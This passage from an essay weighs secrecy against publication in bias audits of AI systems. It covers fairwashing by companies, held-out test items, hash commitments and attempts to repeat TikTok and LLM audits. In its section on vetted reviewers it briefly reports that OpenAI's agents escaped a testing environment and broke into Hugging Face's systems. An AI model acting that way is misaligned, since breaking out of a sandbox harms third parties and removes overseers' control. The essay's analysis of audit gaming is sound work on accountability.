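(The paper has a minus sign where the numerator here has a plus, but adding the volumes in its appendix gives a plus, and the minus can produce probabilities above 1.) With 100 test items, the auditor catches the company about 20 percent of the time when $r$ is 0.1, 75 percent when it is 0.2 and 98 percent when it is 0.3.

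When $\delta$ is zero, the probability is also zero, because a reference with no gap is itself a fair pattern, and a company that moves straight towards fairness never moves further from the reference. The reference in the ten-persona example also has no gap, but the auditor still catches half the cases because yes-or-no answers can't change along a straight line. The company has twelve equally small changes to choose from, and half of them lead away from the reference.

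The result is hard to apply to persona audits. A private reference works best when it contains a gap, for instance because the recruiters who made it preferred one group. In a paired test, a sensible reference would treat the two CVs alike, so $\delta$ is zero. Keeping that reference secret would also be pointless, since anyone who recognises a pair knows that the auditor wants the same answer for both CVs. The auditor therefore has to keep the items in a paired test secret from the company.

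The team also ran simulated audits. Some models used US Census data to predict whether residents of Minnesota had a job, and the team measured the gap between white people and everyone else. Others used photographs of celebrities to predict attributes such as whether the person was smiling, and the team measured the gap between men and women. Simulated companies altered the answers they gave the auditor, and the team recorded how large a gap the companies could hide.

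A company could hide 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap, in most cases all of it. The team then set the auditor's tolerance to the error rate of the best model it had trained for the task and increased the number of test items from 100 to 5,000. The gap that a company could hide fell to zero for recognising smiles. That task is easy, so all competent models give nearly the same answers and the auditor can treat small departures as suspicious. For the other tasks shown, a company could still hide some of the gap however many items the auditor used. Choosing whom to interview is presumably much more like those tasks, since competent recruiters often disagree.

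### Decisions the auditor never checked

A company can also answer honestly during the audit and change its system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how much room this leaves. In their model, an auditor checks the decisions on some people and certifies the system. The company may then switch to any other system that gives the same answers for the people the auditor checked. However well the auditor chose them, the selection-rate gap can grow by at least

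$$\frac{N - B}{s_{\max}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them, $B$ is the number of people the auditor can check, and $s_{\max}$ is the size of the larger group. If $B$ is larger than $N$, the bound is zero.

If a program selects 300 people from each of two groups of 500, there is no gap. The company could then favour group A by selecting the 200 members of A that the program rejects and rejecting the 300 members of B that it selects, so $N$ is 500. If the auditor checks 200 people, the bound is $(500 - 200)/500 = 0.6$, so the gap could rise from zero to 60 percentage points after the audit. This assumes that all 200 people checked are among those 500. A random 200 out of the 1,000 would include only about 100 of them, and the gap could then rise to about 80 points.

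These numbers apply to a company that wants the widest gap it can get, has unlimited computing power, and uses a system flexible enough to memorise the audited people and treat everyone else in any way it likes. Hardly any company fits that description, since real employers mostly want good staff, and a program that rejected nearly everyone in group B would be useless to them and conspicuous to applicants. When Verma and colleagues restricted the company to ordinary statistical models, the gap grew much less than the bound allows. On COMPAS, a set of records about criminal defendants, a simple model had very little room left to widen the gap once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. The bound is best read as a limit on what a certificate can guarantee, not as a prediction of what companies will do.

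The company can exploit that room only if it knows whom the auditor checked. Otherwise it can't tell which decisions to preserve, and any change might contradict an answer the auditor has on file. This is a reason to withhold test items after an audit as well as before it. But an auditor who comes back with new personas would notice a wider gap anyway, so they wouldn't need to keep the old ones secret.

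### When announcing the test works better

Economists have studied a similar choice for schools. Teachers who know what will be in an exam may teach only that, but some may give up on preparing for it if they don't know. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) models the choice as a road with too few police to cover it all. The police can hide, so that drivers might meet them anywhere, or announce where they will be.

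Suppose the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road, and a driver gains 5 dollars from speeding along each mile. If the fine is 100 dollars and the police hide, a driver who speeds along any one mile has a one-in-ten chance of being fined, which costs 10 dollars on average. That is more than the gain, so the driver obeys the limit along the whole road. If the police announced their positions, the driver would slow down only for those 10 miles.

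With a fine of 30 dollars, announcing works better than hiding. If the police hide, speeding now brings an average fine of 3 dollars a mile, which is less than the gain of 5, so the driver speeds all the way. If the police announce where they are, the driver still drives safely for those 10 miles, because a fine of 30 dollars is certain there and exceeds the gain. In general, if $p$ is the share of the road that the police can watch, $f$ the fine and $g$ the gain per mile, hiding works better when $pf > g$ and announcing works better when $pf < g < f$. Lazear concludes that schools should tell students who find learning hard exactly what a test requires, and set a vaguer standard for abler students.

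In a bias audit, each mile corresponds to a kind of job that a screening program handles, and $g$ is what the company saves by leaving the bias in one of them unfixed. A secret test can make the company fix all of them, but only if audits are frequent enough and the consequences of a bad result are serious enough. A company that expects little to happen to it will ignore a secret test, while an announced test might at least get it to fix the announced jobs. People who favour secrecy therefore also need to favour serious penalties, or publicity that has the same effect.

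Audits differ from roads and schools in a way that favours secrecy. A driver who slows down near the police is driving safely there, and a student who learns the announced material knows it, but a company that gives a fair answer to an invented applicant has helped nobody. Lazear's case for announcing a test supports disclosing the audit's subject but not the individual CVs. A company that knows the audit will cover warehouse jobs may improve its treatment of real warehouse applicants.

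In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues review several other economic models. In one, by Ederer and colleagues, an evaluator uses several measures but hides how much each one counts. Hiding the weights can beat every transparent scheme if the people being evaluated dislike risk and know their own strengths better than the evaluator does, because they then spread their effort over all the measures. In most of the models reviewed, some secrecy is a useful defence against gaming. But the results depend on each model's assumptions, and openness can work better where people respond to a known test by really improving.

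### What the company has in its logs

To test a system, an auditor has to send it the test items. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) calls this "indirect data leaking" when the model is closed, because the evaluator gives the vendor the items, often with instructions on how to do the task. Truong and colleagues contrast this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Students remember only a little of the exam and rarely pass it on, whereas a company can store every request sent to its model.

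After the first run, the company the test was meant to be hidden from may have every CV, name and prompt in its logs. Continued secrecy would then hide the test only from outsiders, including the researchers, journalists and rejected applicants who might have checked the audit.

The company still has to find the test among its ordinary traffic. This would be easy with an audit like that of Gao and colleagues, which used thousands of near-identical CVs, but harder with a few hundred accounts that browse a social network at human speed. Godinot and colleagues say that regulators usually announce their audits or are easy to detect, and cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked Japanese regulators' searches for scam adverts. When an employer uses another company's model, the test items may end up in the logs of both. If the auditor can download the model and run it on its own computers, nobody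 else receives the items, so running the test doesn't make it less secret.

Logs also don't contain what the auditor never sends, such as the reference, the measure and the pass mark. An auditor who relies mainly on a private reference can therefore keep it secret through many audits. Paired CVs have to be sent to the system being tested, so an audit that depends on keeping them secret may lose that protection on the first day.

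### Keeping a used test useful

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, has faced the same problem. In its testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, it calls the puzzles it sends to outside companies "semi-private" because it expects some to leak over time. It requires each company to agree not to retain the data, and it releases a new version of the test roughly every year. It also compares scores on the hidden puzzles with scores on published ones, since a change in the difference can indicate that the hidden set has leaked. A bias auditor could similarly compare results for published and unpublished names.

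These precautions suit an evaluator that companies want to work with. An auditor who tests a company without its consent can't ask it to sign an agreement. The agreement is also only a promise from the company being tested, so it protects least against the dishonest companies that secrecy is meant to guard against.

Godinot and colleagues propose a technical solution in which the company sees all the possible test items but never learns which ones the auditor checks. The auditor and the company first agree on a large set of candidate items. The company runs its system on all of them and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the answers, which would expose any later change. The auditor then looks up a random selection of the answers using private information retrieval, a form of encryption that hides from a database's owner which entries someone has read. To hide a gap reliably, the company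 now has to alter answers throughout the larger set. The auditor also includes a few items whose true answers it already knows, perhaps from sending them through the public service earlier, and detects manipulation if the company has altered any of these.

In simulations, each company tried to hide half its gap. On the COMPAS data, with race as the trait, the company had to change 39 answers in an ordinary audit and 156 under the new protocol. When the auditor knew 50 items, its chance of detecting the changes rose from 68 to 90 percent. In many other settings the protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection, but sometimes that chance remained very low. On a set of social media posts in which the smaller group made up 8 percent of the items, it rose from 1.5 to 2.8 percent. The protocol also needs a regulator that can compel the company to take part. Even then, a company can alter its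 answers across the whole candidate set and hope that the auditor knows none of the altered ones.

If the company will recognise the test, the auditor can also check its answers against a second source. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a company that answers a regulator through a special channel. If that channel is the auditor's only source, no number of queries will expose answers that the company has altered to meet the fairness threshold. The paper therefore proposes comparing those answers with something the company can't tailor to the auditor, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. In a test on census data, the auditor had to guess people's gender from their names, with 94.2 percent accuracy, and still detected manipulation in 70 percent of cases by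 cross-checking 127 of its 750 queries. The auditor has to estimate the accuracy of the match independently of the company, because the company could use a figure it supplied to explain away its alterations. If the auditor collects the second set of answers with personas, those personas have to pass for ordinary users, so they still need to be kept secret.

An auditor who can inspect a model's internals may need less secrecy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small models with gaps of various sizes and tested how well an auditor could estimate the gap. More queries and more computing power helped more than access to the model's internal calculations. They then trained 1,500 models to test whether an auditor could tell if a developer had reported the model's real response to a query or its response to another input. Internal access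 was decisive for this task. The models were tiny compared with a commercial chatbot, so this is only an early indication. Companies also resist giving such access because it could reveal trade secrets.

### Mistakes in a secret test

An auditor who hides a test from the company usually hides it from everyone who could find mistakes in it. Readers can see the wrong sign in the formula for $P$ because the 2025 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues includes the full proof. A similar mistake in a private list of names could go unnoticed for years. If the company suspected a mistake, it would have to argue from its own logs, and outsiders couldn't judge the complaint.

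Defenders of secrecy can reply that people trust some hidden tests. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades in different demographic groups. Outside specialists monitor how individual questions perform. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software on images that it often keeps secret even after the test, but publishes detailed results. Truong and colleagues conclude from such cases that evaluators should hide a test's content but publish its design.

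If an auditor published only the design of a bias audit, readers could object that a one-word answer about a single CV is nothing like real hiring. But without seeing the test items, they couldn't spot a badly chosen name, such as Maurice or Jerome, which failed to signal race in Bertrand and Mullainathan's survey. The auditor could show the items in confidence to a few independent reviewers, who would catch many mistakes at little risk, provided they were competent and the company had no say in choosing them.

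Confidential review also matters because the auditor may not be honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports that earlier defences against manipulation all treat the company as the adversary and the auditor as trusted, and that none covers a company that colludes with the auditor. Such an auditor could give the company the personas or the reference in advance. The public would see an apparently clean result from an officially secret test, and nobody outside could show that anything was wrong without the test items.

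## The case for publishing the rules and withholding the test items

Readers mostly need an audit's rules to judge it, while a company mostly needs the exact test items to prepare for it. An auditor can therefore publish how it conveys each trait, how it chooses names, what it measures and what result counts as bias, but withhold the items and any reference answers, which would let the company pass every time (Theorem 3.2). Versions of this compromise differ in how long the auditor withholds the items and who may see them in the meantime.

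### Held-out items

Held-out items are test items that an auditor keeps from the company and the public, either until it uses them or permanently. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of how well language models handle grammar and translation, withholds its items permanently. It publishes the method, the results for every model and some sample items, including ten to twenty on grammar for each language. The samples come from sentences written for the test but never used in it. A bias auditor could likewise publish twenty spare CVs. Readers could then object if the CVs looked nothing like real applications, and the company still wouldn't see the CVs used in the actual test.

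Samples are much worse at exposing occasional faults. If one name in 25 fails to signal race, a sample of twenty CVs with randomly chosen names will include no faulty name about 44 percent of the time.

*M-GATE* concedes two further weaknesses. The test items still reach the provider of each model tested and are not yet rotated. Outside researchers also can't rerun the test to check a score.

For its 2006 test of face recognition, NIST, the US standards institute, supplied both the images and the test environment, so developers didn't need to receive the images. NIST also publishes figures, in *FRTE Demographics*, on how error rates vary by age, sex and race. An auditor of hiring software could withhold test items in the same way only if the company handed over its program.

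### A public template with a private draw

An auditor can publish even the ingredients of the test if it keeps the combinations secret. Suppose it publishes 100 names for each of four racial groups, 200 CVs without names and 50 job adverts. (The numbers are invented.) The number of possible test items is

$$4 \times 100 \times 200 \times 50 = 4{,}000{,}000$$

The auditor secretly draws 4,000 of these. To keep the comparison matched, it picks 1,000 of the 10,000 possible pairings of a CV with an advert and submits each pairing four times, each time under a random name from a different group. Every possible item has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in the test.

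The random draw makes it much harder for a company to alter only the answers the audit measures. By the formula from Godinot and colleagues, a company that knows the draw can hide an 8-point gap between two groups by changing 80 answers, which is 8 percent of the 1,000 items in each group. A company that knows only the template has to change 8 percent of the million possible items in each group, or 80,000. The random draw also lets readers treat the measured gap as an estimate for the whole family of four million items, give or take about 3 points if the program's answers differ on one pair in five, as in the earlier example. A gap measured on 4,000 hand-picked items would describe only those items.

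The figure of four million overstates the variety, however, because the family contains only 400 names. A company that equalises its treatment of those names has dealt with every item. The auditor could publish the rule for choosing names and withhold the names, but this design would soon reveal them. Each name would appear about ten times in the first run, and the chance that any particular name didn't appear is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. An auditor who wants to keep some names unseen has to ration them. Using 20 per group in each run would make the list last five runs.

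### Has the company complied or gamed?

Suppose a company reads the template and changes its program until it treats all four million items fairly. Someone who favours publishing the rules can argue that the company has complied and the audit has worked. This is a good argument if the company made a general change. The easiest way to make 400 names irrelevant is probably to remove names before the program scores a CV, which also helps real applicants whose names aren't on the list.

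The argument fails if the bias lies outside the family. A program might have an 8-point gap among real applicants, with 3 points coming from their names and 5 from the clubs and colleges they mention. If the company removes the names, the gap on a template that varies only names falls to zero, but real applicants still face a gap of 5 points. Keita and colleagues' study suggests this is a realistic worry, because much of the salary gap they found came from the wording of the CVs, which such a template would have missed.

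The company's program might also recognise the 200 published CVs and treat only those fairly. A random draw from the family would not catch this, since every item in the family would pass. The auditor needs a second, unpublished family with different CVs and cues. If the gap is zero on the published family and 6 points on the unpublished one, the company has probably fitted its program to the template.

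A clean result on a published family supports a claim only about that family. To claim more, the auditor has to argue that the family resembles the real applicants the program judges, and readers can assess that argument because the template is public.

### Keeping the timetable private

An auditor who returns every year can randomise the timing as well as the items. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure between 0 and 1 to a regulator twice a year for six years. An auditor compares four of the twelve reports with the true figure, and flags a report if the difference exceeds

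$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the reported figure and $n$ the number of cases behind it. For a figure of 0.5 based on 1,000 cases, the limit is 0.031. The simulated company overstates its figure by 0.05, so the auditor would flag any such report that it checked.

A company that knew the timetable told the truth in the four audited rounds and overstated its figure in the other eight. The auditor detected nothing in any of the 30 simulated runs. When the auditor drew the four rounds at random and kept them secret, in all 30 runs it caught a company that always overstated, after 1.3 rounds on average. It also caught a company that guessed which four rounds would be audited and was honest only in those, after 2.1 rounds on average. That result was very likely, because the guessing company escapes only if it picks the right set of four rounds from 495 possible sets.

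Keeping the timing of audits private isn't enough if the company can choose how much evidence to supply. A simulated company that based its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000 raised the limit to about 0.098, so an overstatement of 0.05 passed even in audited rounds. Requiring at least 500 cases caught this at the first check, and the auditor could announce that rule without weakening it. The rule would also flag an honest company that had few cases. For a paired test, the equivalent is a published minimum number of pairs.

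These simulations use synthetic data. They assume that the auditor knows the true figure exactly, and they leave out profits and penalties, so they can't predict what real companies would do. They also model figures that a company reports about itself, whereas an auditor using personas collects the answers directly. Even in a persona audit, a company that knew the dates could still limit fair treatment to the audit period.

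### A scoring rule that can be public

Some weaknesses of a published test come from how it is scored, and an auditor can fix those without hiding anything. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, considered a regulator that limits how much harmful content a platform shows to children. A classifier scores each post from 0 to 1, and the platform passes if the posts it shows average at most 0.20. But versions of the same harmful message can get very different scores. Their invented catalogue has four harmless posts and three harmful messages, each in two versions.

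| Harmful message | Score of the original | Score of the altered version | Score of both after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| H2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| H3 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.90 |

Let $H$ be the share of harmful posts in what the platform shows, $M$ the average score, and $a$ the lowest score that any harmful post can get. Harmful posts contribute at least $a \times H$ to the average, so $M \geq aH$, and therefore

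$$H \leq \frac{M}{a}$$

With the original scores, $a$ is 0.10, and a platform that just passes has $H \leq 0.20/0.10 = 2.0$. Since a share can't exceed 1, the regulator learns nothing from the pass. The fix is to publish which versions count as equivalent and give each of them the highest score in its class. The lowest score of a harmful post is then 0.85, and $H \leq 0.20/0.85 = 0.235$, so at most 23.5 percent of the posts a passing platform shows are harmful. Burnat and Davidson simulated a platform that maximised its own benefit within the limit, and the share of harmful posts it showed fell from 100 percent with the original scores to 7.4 percent with the repaired ones.

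Persona audits of social media have the same problem. Morosini and colleagues counted a post on X as toxic if its score passed a published cut-off. An auditor who scores posts one at a time this way can't tell a less toxic feed from one whose toxic posts are worded differently. Scoring by class would remove that ambiguity for every version the auditor included.

The repair does not cover new versions from outside the published family, a limit it shares with the CV template. It also depends on the classifier recognising at least one version of each harmful message. If the highest score in some harmful class were only 0.05, the bound would be 4 and passing would again provide no information. Like the audit simulations, this study uses synthetic data. The inequality holds for any mix of posts a platform might show, but nobody has yet measured $a$ on a real platform.

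### Releasing the items afterwards

Releasing the test items after an audit would let outsiders check them. In *LLM Olympiad*, Cruz and Aji (2026) propose tests of language models modelled on school mathematics olympiads. The organisers publish the rules in advance, including the format, scoring and computing limits, while a small committee keeps the problems secret. Each company commits to one version of its model before anyone outside the committee sees a problem. The organisers run every model with the same software, publish the scores, and then publish the problems and scoring code.

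Applied to hiring software, this approach would let a company use the evidence to dispute a finding, and let everyone else judge the dispute. The company couldn't have tuned the audited version to the test items, because it would already have committed to that version. An auditor who tests a public service without the company's cooperation can't get that commitment, so they have to rely on recording the dates.

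Until the test items are released, readers have to trust the auditor. The auditor should announce the release date before the test, because otherwise it could postpone the release indefinitely if the items turn out to be embarrassing. The release may also come too late for a rejected applicant who needs the evidence for a complaint.

Released items are of little use for testing later systems. If the auditor writes a completely new set each year, a change in the gap might come from the new items and not from the company's program. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) suggests replacing a fixed fraction in every round. An auditor with 4,000 items could retire and publish 1,000 a year. Readers could inspect the retired items, and consecutive audits would still share 3,000. But some of the shared items would be in use for a fourth year, with three earlier runs in the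 company's logs.

Other test makers produce new items automatically. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) builds private tests from newly posted research papers and uses each test only once. *EnigmaForge* (2026) generates puzzles from random seeds, on the principle that "Nothing needs to stay secret because nothing is fixed." Personas are harder to mass-produce because, although a program can quickly invent a thousand applicants, someone still has to ask people what they infer from the names.

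### A fingerprint of the persona file

Delayed release raises another doubt, which is whether the file that the auditor publishes is the one it used. A cryptographic commitment can settle most of this. It relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and it is not feasible to find a different file that matches. The procedure has four steps:

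1. The auditor puts the personas, the prompts and the analysis plan in a file, and adds a long random string.
2. It publishes the fingerprint of the file, with the date.
3. It runs the test.
4. It publishes the file, and anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare.

Cruz and Aji include a similar step, in which the organisers publish the hash of an encrypted archive of the problems. The random string matters most when the template is public. If an auditor published a separate fingerprint for each CV without adding a random string, the company could compute the fingerprints of all four million possible CVs in seconds and see which ones the auditor had drawn.

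A commitment protects against an auditor who replaces names after seeing that they spoiled the results. It also protects an honest auditor from being accused of this. But the file's fingerprint can't show whether the names were well chosen, whether the auditor gave the company a copy in advance, or whether the auditor reported the answers truthfully.

An auditor could also commit to twenty files, test them all, and reveal only the one with the most striking result. If an unbiased program has a 5 percent chance of failing each test, the chance that it fails at least one of twenty independent tests is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 percent. To prevent this, auditors could enter every commitment in a public register and account for each one later, including those whose tests found no bias.

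An auditor who wants to reuse the test items can reveal only some of them. In the scheme that Wohnig and colleagues propose, testers first publish hashes of the questions and answers, and later reveal a random subset for others to check. For a persona audit, each item would have its own hash and its own random string, and someone other than the auditor has to choose which items to reveal. If a tenth of the 4,000 items were faulty, a random sample of forty would include at least one faulty item about 99 percent of the time. If only one in a hundred were faulty, the figure would be 33 percent.

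### Vetted reviewers

An auditor can also show the items to a few reviewers in confidence, much as EU law lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest platforms. Reviewers given the whole persona file could rerun the test.

The value of such a review depends on its terms, which can be very restrictive. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

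In that case, OpenAI controlled access to its own records. An auditor controls access to its persona file, and it too may prefer reviewers who don't ask awkward questions. A better arrangement would let someone else choose the reviewers, who could publish their conclusions without the auditor's approval as long as they didn't reveal the test items. Even then, the public would learn only whether the reviewers were satisfied.

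### AILuminate: half for practice, half hidden

MLCommons, a non-profit association of companies and academics, already withholds some of the items in its test of whether chatbots give dangerous or otherwise unacceptable answers. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which covers twelve kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Version 1.0 does not test for bias, but a working group has been developing pairs of prompts that differ only in gender.

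MLCommons bought prompts from three main suppliers and drew two random sets of 12,000 from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Companies practise on one set, and MLCommons grades their systems on the other. A system that has not been tuned to the practice prompts should do about equally well on both. A tenth of the practice set is public, and the rest is available on request. MLCommons also keeps prompts in reserve that it can rotate into the grading set.

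MLCommons' *Technical Users* page sets out four versions of the test.

| Version | Prompts | Licence for the prompts | Who judges the answers | May the results be published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open (CC-BY 4.0) | Open-source model | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | MLCommons licence | Open-source model | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons licence | MLCommons' private models | No |
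| Official | 12,000 | Confidential | MLCommons' private models | Yes |

The other terms are strict. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a company may not analyse the hazard topics and tune its chatbot to selectively refuse questions about them. If it advertises a grade, the system it sells must have the same weights, system prompt and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Even an accidental violation can lead to a permanent ban. Companies may cite only official results, and must state the language, the test version and the date they looked up the grade.

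A bias auditor could adopt the random split almost unchanged. The ban on publishing practice results stops companies from advertising scores on prompts they have rehearsed, but it is harder to defend because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* apply it to everyone. A researcher whose results on the 1,200 open prompts cast doubt on an official grade would break the guidelines by publishing those results. A rule for bias audits could restrict only the audited companies.

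MLCommons also keeps confidential the exact make-up of the group of language models that judges the chatbots' answers, because a company could otherwise build the same judges into its product and filter out whatever they would mark down. But this secrecy prevents outsiders from inspecting the judges, whose mistakes Ghosh and colleagues think are the largest source of error in the grades. An audit of CV screening could avoid the problem because a yes or a no needs no judge, but an audit of a chatbot's advice could not.

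### Gatekeepers and leaks

People who want full publication object that withholding items always requires everyone else to trust whoever guards them. Wohnig and colleagues write that private tests "shift epistemic authority to the curator", who alone controls access, updates and scoring. AILuminate's ties to industry would worry a sceptic. One of its three chairs works at Google, which was among the first companies whose systems MLCommons graded, and companies that sponsored the work could choose to have their systems included. People from industry probably made the test better, and nothing suggests that anyone leaked a prompt, but outsiders have no way to check.

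Fingerprints and random openings reduce how much people have to take on trust. But they only work on files, so they can't detect a leak in conversation, which might be the most damaging kind. Wohnig and colleagues propose spreading control among many people who check each other's work and lose standing if they do it badly. That makes it harder for one dishonest curator to rig a result, but it gives more people access to the items.

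Those who favour secrecy object that the chance of a leak grows over time. Suppose that each person who can see the persona file has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in any given year. With 20 such people, the chance of at least one leak is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or 33 percent, in the first year and 87 percent within five years. The 2 percent figure is invented, and real leaks are unlikely to be independent. Each run also sends the items to the company again. Many leading AI providers let customers switch off prompt storage, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), but the auditor can't verify that a provider has complied.

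Ghosh and colleagues list leaked prompts among the many ways their test could fail. MLCommons periodically adds new prompts and compares the results on old and new ones. As of version 1.0, it did not search the internet for leaked prompts or plant marked text that would reveal whether a model had trained on the test.

A bias auditor can reliably detect a leak by comparing old and new items only if the test is large. If the program again disagrees with itself on one pair in five, an auditor with 1,000 old pairs and 1,000 new ones can't tell a difference of less than about 4 points from chance. With 100 of each, the limit is about 12 points, so the auditor could easily miss a leak that hid the whole 8-point gap in the earlier example.

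## Whether publication lets others repeat and correct an audit

People who favour publication mainly want others to be able to repeat an audit and correct its mistakes. Researchers reproduce an audit by running the same test again from its published materials, and replicate it by testing the same claim with new personas, data or systems. For example, if an auditor reports that a CV-screening program favours white-named applicants by 5 points, another auditor could try to reproduce the result by submitting the same CVs, or to replicate it by writing new CVs with new names. If the gap appears again with the new CVs, it is less likely to be an accident of the first auditor's choices.

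Part of an audit can be reproduced without access to the system. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026), a study of how far personas shift a model's political answers, came with its 12 persona prompts, 63,700 raw answers and scripts that rebuild every reported number. Readers can use these to check the analysis even after the models are no longer available. But someone has to run the test again to find out whether a system still behaves the same way, and that can be very hard.

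### Repeating the TikTok audits

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues tried to repeat earlier sock-puppet audits of TikTok's For You feed. They worked mainly from a 2022 study by Boeker and Urman and a 2024 study by Vombatkere and colleagues, both about how the feed responds when a user watches or likes a video or follows an account. The attempt took about nine person-months over five months.

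Some of the trouble came from the earlier papers. Boeker and Urman's published code lacked a description of its database, so the team had to infer one from the rest of the code. Vombatkere and colleagues' link to their code did not work. Details such as how long an account should watch a video were missing, and in places the code did not match the paper's description.

TikTok had also changed. About one item in 20 was now a livestream and one in four an advert, far more than in the earlier studies. Its web pages were structured differently in different countries and changed several times during the new study, so the researchers had to rewrite the program that read them.

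| Obstacle | Would fuller disclosure have removed it? |
|---|---|
| Incomplete code, or a dead link to it | Yes, if the auditors had put all of it in a permanent archive |
| Missing watch times and account details | Yes |
| No record of the videos shown in the original run | Yes; without one, nobody can tell new videos from a new algorithm |
| Accounts interested in a sports event that was long over | No, but the auditors could have chosen a lasting topic |
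| New page structure, more adverts and livestreams | No |
| Accounts banned by TikTok | No |

Mosnar and colleagues think that if auditors followed normal practice in machine learning research, they could easily prevent the problems they cause themselves. They don't say how much of the nine months those problems took up. Even with perfect files from the earlier teams, they would have had to adapt the code to the new site.

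### What had changed on TikTok

The team ran its accounts in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's study. It tested 17 scenarios, each with a pair of accounts that browsed at the same time. One account was a control, and in most scenarios the other differed from it in only one way, such as its location or whether it liked certain videos. Each account was meant to go through 250 videos in each of four sessions.

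The earlier studies found that following a creator affected the feed most and that watching a video for longer had about as much effect as liking it, but Mosnar and colleagues found that watching had the strongest effect. The similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically had also fallen from 35 to 10 percent. Mosnar and colleagues did reproduce one result. About 36 percent of the videos matched the interests they had given their accounts, within the 30 to 50 percent that Vombatkere and colleagues had reported.

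It would be natural to conclude that TikTok now pays more attention to watching, but the result depends heavily on the measure. As a feed becomes more personal, it should contain less popular videos, and its hashtags should have less in common with those in the control account's feed. The two measures gave nearly opposite answers for accounts that chose videos or creators at random:

| What the account did | Fall in video popularity (control account in brackets) | Change in hashtag similarity to the control |
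|---|---|---|
| Liked videos or followed creators | 67% (18%) | Up 9% for liking and 1.5% for following |
| Watched some videos for longer | 2% (38%) | Down 2% |

The popularity results suggest that likes and follows matter and watching doesn't, but the hashtag results suggest that only watching makes the two feeds diverge. A change of 2 percent is small, and most scenarios used only one pair of accounts. The team repeated a few scenarios and found no significant differences, but I would put little weight on the new ranking.

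Small changes in the simulated behaviour also affected TikTok's recommendations. Liking random videos seemed to make TikTok try out a wider range of topics, whereas liking videos on chosen topics eventually brought more videos on those topics.

After the study, the team used EU data protection law to request TikTok's records of the accounts. The watch histories matched almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. The same was true of ordinary accounts that used only the website. TikTok's algorithm may not have used those likes and follows. If so, the study can't show that likes and follows have become less important. Publishing every file the original auditors had would not have revealed this problem.

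### The same model name, a year later

Language models ought to be easier to test again, because an auditor can send the same text to the same model name and needs no accounts or web pages. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, checked how well this works with an audit of start-up funding. Each model read a pitch and a founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The profile varied the founder's name, which signalled gender and origin, and the university, which was either elite (such as Harvard) or less prestigious (such as the University of Utah). With 36 names, two levels of prestige, three countries and 25 repeats, each run needed

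$$36 \times 2 \times 3 \times 25 = 5{,}400 \text{ calls}$$

Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls to models from five providers. The October run, which used six different pitches, made 194,400 of them. The comparison of one model with itself a year later uses 10,800 calls.

Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available for that comparison. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek's had withdrawn it from the service Facchini used. Facchini requested GPT-4.1 by the same dated name each time, with character-for-character identical prompts. The table gives five of the nine effects measured. Each is the difference between average investments divided by the typical spread of the amounts, and by convention 0.2 counts as small.

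| Effect on the amount invested | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French name, compared with white American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese university, compared with US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British university, compared with US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

If nothing had changed, a difference this large across all nine effects would arise about once in 200 comparisons. That is fairly good evidence that the overall pattern changed. It is much weaker evidence that any single effect changed, because none of the nine changes remained significant once Facchini corrected for the number of tests and treated the 36 names, rather than the thousands of calls, as the sample. We can't be confident, for example, that the preference for French names disappeared.

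The cause is also unknown. OpenAI says it changes the configuration of its servers a few times a year, which can alter the output of an unchanged model, but Facchini can't rule out that a different model was answering. In 2025 the audit software didn't record which model had replied, so the only evidence that it was GPT-4.1 is the code that requested it.

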